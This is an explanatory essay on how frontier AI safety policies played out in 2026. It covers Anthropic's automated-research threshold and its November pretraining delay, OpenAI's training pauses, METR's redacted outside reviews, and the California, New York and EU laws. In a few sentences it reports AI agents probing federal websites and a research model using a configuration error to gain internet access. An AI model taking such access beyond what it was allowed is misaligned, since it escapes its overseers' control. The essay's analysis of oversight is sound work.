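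Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals that the company says are not hard commitments. Anthropic grades its own progress and says it will try not to lower a goal merely because it is failing to reach it. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it reached that goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Publishing dated goals seems to help get work done, but it doesn't oblige the company to wait if the work is late.

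### Two years of progress in one

In autumn 2026 Anthropic reached the most important threshold in the new policy, the one for automated research. The threshold is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, provided that the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason and further acceleration is likely.

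Twice the rate means two years of normal progress in one year. Suppose that in a normal year training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that "effective" compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Over two such years it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times, so the threshold would be growth of about 81 times in one year, not 18. Doubling every researcher's productivity might not be enough, because research also depends on other things, such as computing power. The normal rate is either the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher.

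Anthropic had revised the definition twice that year. The July change made the threshold harder to meet, because it doesn't count as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow it down by as much. Anthropic conceded that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic announced in a document for investors that it had met the threshold. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had filed a prospectus with the US securities regulator on 26 October. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company warned in an amendment on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In another amendment on 10 November, it said it had done so, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that this model did not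 meet the threshold, though it wasn't certain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a particular model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. He found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Acting on a forecast is sensible here, because by the time faster progress shows up in test results, the research behind it is already done. Anthropic admits in the amendments that it has previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the line. But outsiders can't check the forecast because, according to Zinner, Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when.

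Meeting the threshold didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Under version 3.4, it had to continue its own plans for that threshold, including the security projects and logging, and publish Risk Reports on them, with at least one outside reviewer. The promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing and on whether Anthropic has a highly capable model or, in the case where it is ahead, is about to have one. Version 2.2 would have been stricter. Its threshold for dramatically faster AI progress was worded differently but covered much the same danger, and it required Anthropic to have at least enough security to prevent theft by states, which version 3.4 instead recommends to the industry.

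### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called for laws to slow down frontier AI and described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, though those already on sale stayed available. Anthropic will now also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude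 model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). This wait slows the loop that the research threshold is about.

Management seems to have chosen these steps, and the policy didn't require them. Amodei calls them "voluntary and unilateral". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes his paragraph about the delay. In it, he writes that "we recently decided" to require better alignment and security than the company then had, and that no incident had prompted this. He also writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that no competitor would soon catch up, and the policy's promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead depends on such evidence.

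The decision is still evidence against the most cynical view of the company. A month earlier, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Six weeks is a significant delay in a race that close, if the company would otherwise have started training in November.

Sceptics doubt that "if". A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and have planned to spend the next few weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking a pause announced so publicly would be egregious, and that someone inside would blow the whistle. Investors didn't treat the news as a setback, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports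 that the shares jumped. Mowshowitz's objection is broader. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls even its best practices "woefully inadequate".

The delay also differs from the conditional pause commitment Habryka had wanted, because nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted it from the policy. In the paragraph announcing it, Amodei gives a minimum length and says what the time is for, but doesn't say how secure the weights or how well aligned the models must be before pretraining starts.

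## Did other companies, outside reviewers or the law make such promises harder to break?

Other companies, outside reviewers and the law did make such promises harder to break, but less than Greenblatt had hoped. By late 2026 the leading American AI companies all had written policies, METR was reading Anthropic's confidential data, and California could fine companies for breaking rules they had published. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind could do less under their policies if competitors did less, METR couldn't halt anything, and companies could still rewrite the rules that California enforced.

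### Did the policies spread?

Greenblatt had wanted other companies to write policies too, however weak, and they soon did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published theirs by May 2024, when sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. Each company promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, that would define intolerable levels of risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. When OpenAI (2025) reported on its progress shortly before the Paris summit, it pointed to the Preparedness Framework it already had. The commitments therefore changed little for OpenAI, but they gave companies such as Meta and Amazon a deadline for writing their first policies.

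Nobody enforces the Seoul commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists both a promise to halt development and a procedure for updating the policy among the elements that companies' policies tend to share. Anthropic's first policy also had both, which meant the company could change its own pause clause, and most of the industry has the same problem.

The leading companies also made some of their commitments depend on what competitors do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has built or released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind was vaguer, writing in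 its February 2025 revision that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic's promises to delay have depended on competitors since version 3.0 of its policy, which came a year later. OpenAI's conditions are fairly specific, but a company that only has to be safer than its least careful competitor could end up far below its original standard.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to score the public behaviour of sixteen companies against eight commitments from 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. These results are at best a rough guide to RSPs, because the White House commitments are less specific and a company that protects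 its weights well but doesn't say so publicly would also score zero on that measure. Still, the results suggest that companies neglect to document the protection that Anthropic's first pause clause depended on.

### Did OpenAI's policy make it pause?

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, and its written policy accounts for at most part of the first pause. The policy defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI won't deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The April 2025 version didn't specify the safeguards for Critical models, but it required OpenAI to halt further development at that level until it had specified them.

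On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.) OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company was moving its research onto systems with stricter isolation from the internet, and had extended its monitoring, which now used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

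OpenAI gave the possible Critical rating as one of two reasons for these steps. The other was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had responded to that incident by immediately stopping some research work that could run code or reach the internet. The pause doesn't match the written rule very closely. It covered more than Astra, while some Astra training continued on systems that met the new requirements. OpenAI also wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. The threshold probably added urgency and gave outsiders a definite question to ask about the model, but OpenAI's managers seem to have decided for themselves what to stop and for how long.

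The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, puts the decision hours after OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. But by OpenAI's dates, the pause had begun five days before that disclosure. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a likelier cause: a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. That was a security incident rather than a model crossing a capability threshold, so the framework's levels don't explain this pause.

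The condition for resuming was also loose. KQED quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, but outsiders can't check how confident OpenAI is. During the pause, however, OpenAI proposed something better. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally a "safety case", a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. By November OpenAI had introduced such cases, cut its frontier training off from the live internet, and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

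In August, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later it delayed its own next model, and again its policy hadn't required it to.

Mowshowitz described roughly this pattern that same summer in *Anthropic Risk Report*. If a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. If a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, he expects the company to act as if it had crossed. He would prefer companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a case shouldn't count. The 2026 pauses fit the second half of his prediction fairly well. They are good news about how companies behave when they are worried, but they do little to help outsiders predict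 what a company will do when it isn't worried.

### What could outside reviewers find out?

Greenblatt had counted on METR, among others, to hold Anthropic to account. In 2026 METR got much more access to the company than anyone could reasonably have expected in 2023, and it was willing to criticise what it found.

METR's first review of Anthropic's work on automated research was quite harsh. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support the claim, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.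 Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. So METR had found a poor argument for a probably correct conclusion, rather than a hidden danger, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. The quality of the argument matters because, since version 2.0, Anthropic's policy has depended more on written arguments than on tests with a pass mark.

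By November it was a much closer call whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold for automated research, which requires progress at twice the normal rate. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public version of Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version.

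At that rate a company makes 12 × 1.97 = 23.64 months of normal progress in a year, about 11 days short of the 24 months the threshold requires. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. The public wording was true, but it would have been just as true at 1.2, and a reader would naturally have assumed a wider margin. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic wrote in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. Anthropic's judgement was therefore defensible, but its public account wasn't very informative about how close the call was. People outside the company know this only because METR could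 compare the two versions.

METR published a broader study on the same day. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. An index combining many benchmarks gave an estimate of 1.9 times, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

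Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

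Anthropic's reason has some merit, since publishing methods for speeding up AI research could make the race worse. But as AI research itself becomes the danger, the same documents increasingly contain both trade secrets and evidence about the danger, so the redactions grow where they matter most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR reported that no company had held back anything important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted in the text.

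Even the redacted version was enough for some readers to form their own view. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the private material, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic announced the same thing four days later. METR's work may have sped up the decision, but Anthropic had warned investors before METR published, so it is hard to give METR much of the credit.

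This comes close to the outside review Greenblatt proposed in his later comment. The main difference is that Anthropic apparently arranged these reviews by choice. Anthropic judged that neither Risk Report covered a model that had crossed the research threshold, so its policy didn't require an outside review of either.

Companies have since made the access more permanent. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees, and that Anthropic could require narrow redactions to their reports but couldn't veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, covering four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They work on site within an agreed scope, under rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, and OpenAI can redact confidential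 information and ask for delays in publication. Evaluators who are on site every week are less likely to learn of something only when they are given a finished report. But the companies still made these arrangements voluntarily, and an evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for its access has some reason to be careful about what it says.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is less visible. It has used its power to appoint directors, choosing the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. It isn't publicly clear whether the Trust has ever used its newer power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report. That makes it hard to judge whether the Trust would stand up to Anthropic's management, as the missing supermajority figure did in 2023.

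### Can a company rewrite the rules it must follow?

Unlike METR and the Trust, California can fine developers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, an AI news site, the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes their capability thresholds, their safeguards and how they handle catastrophic risks from using their models internally. If one of them breaks its own framework or makes a false statement about its compliance, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

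This is a change from 2023, when a company that broke its RSP risked only embarrassment. But the law doesn't set how strict the framework must be, and a company may change it at any time as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Suppose a framework contains a promise to pause training until the company's security is good enough. The company breaks the law if it keeps training anyway, but not if it first removes the promise and then publishes the new text and its reasons in time. In this respect the law is weaker than version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy, which required the company to publish changes before they took effect. A fine of $1 million is also small for these companies. Anthropic has signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, according to a list of complaints that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

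New York revised its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California generally gives them 15 days. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit requirement seems the most useful addition, because an attorney general can hardly punish a breach that nobody outside the company knows about.

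The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, secure their models and report serious incidents, whatever their own policies say. A voluntary code of practice offers one way to show compliance. Signatories write a safety framework and promise to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable by criteria they set themselves. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines are for breaching the Act, not the company's own policy, but a company can't escape the duty to reduce risks by rewriting its policy. On paper, European law is therefore the strongest constraint, though much depends on how much risk the Commission is willing to accept.

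A company also has some choice about which document it puts forward. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to match the Californian and European requirements, and noted that its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond those requirements. The new framework covers externally deployed models, and internal ones only in some cases connected with models getting around human oversight. Both of OpenAI's 2026 pauses concerned models in training, so the framework may barely cover the decisions that mattered most that year.

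Anthropic did the same thing first. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, complained that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its RSP, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended both this document and the changes in version 3.0 of the RSP as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, Anthropic could break an important promise in its RSP without breaking the rules that California enforces. Having two documents is understandable, because a company that risks a fine for every broken promise will promise less, and a separate legal text leaves it free to be more ambitious elsewhere. But the arrangement raises Habryka's worry about forecasts and promises again.

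Christiano had predicted that RSPs would help to bring about such laws, and in California they almost certainly did. In SB 53's findings, the legislature described publishing such frameworks as a practice that major developers had already established voluntarily, and gave their inconsistency as a reason for making it compulsory. Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in passing the law, when regulating AI was very unpopular, and argued for a stronger version. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the law, with its thresholds, safeguards and published updates, plainly has the form of an RSP.

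Campos's fear that legislators would copy weak policies also came partly true, since California made such policies compulsory but let the companies decide what they contain. A stricter law may not have been possible, since California's governor had vetoed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, the year before. The companies' influence doesn't always make the law stronger. In October 2026 a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, and Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals of their own to regulate frontier AI, according to the newsletter Transformer in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and none had become law.
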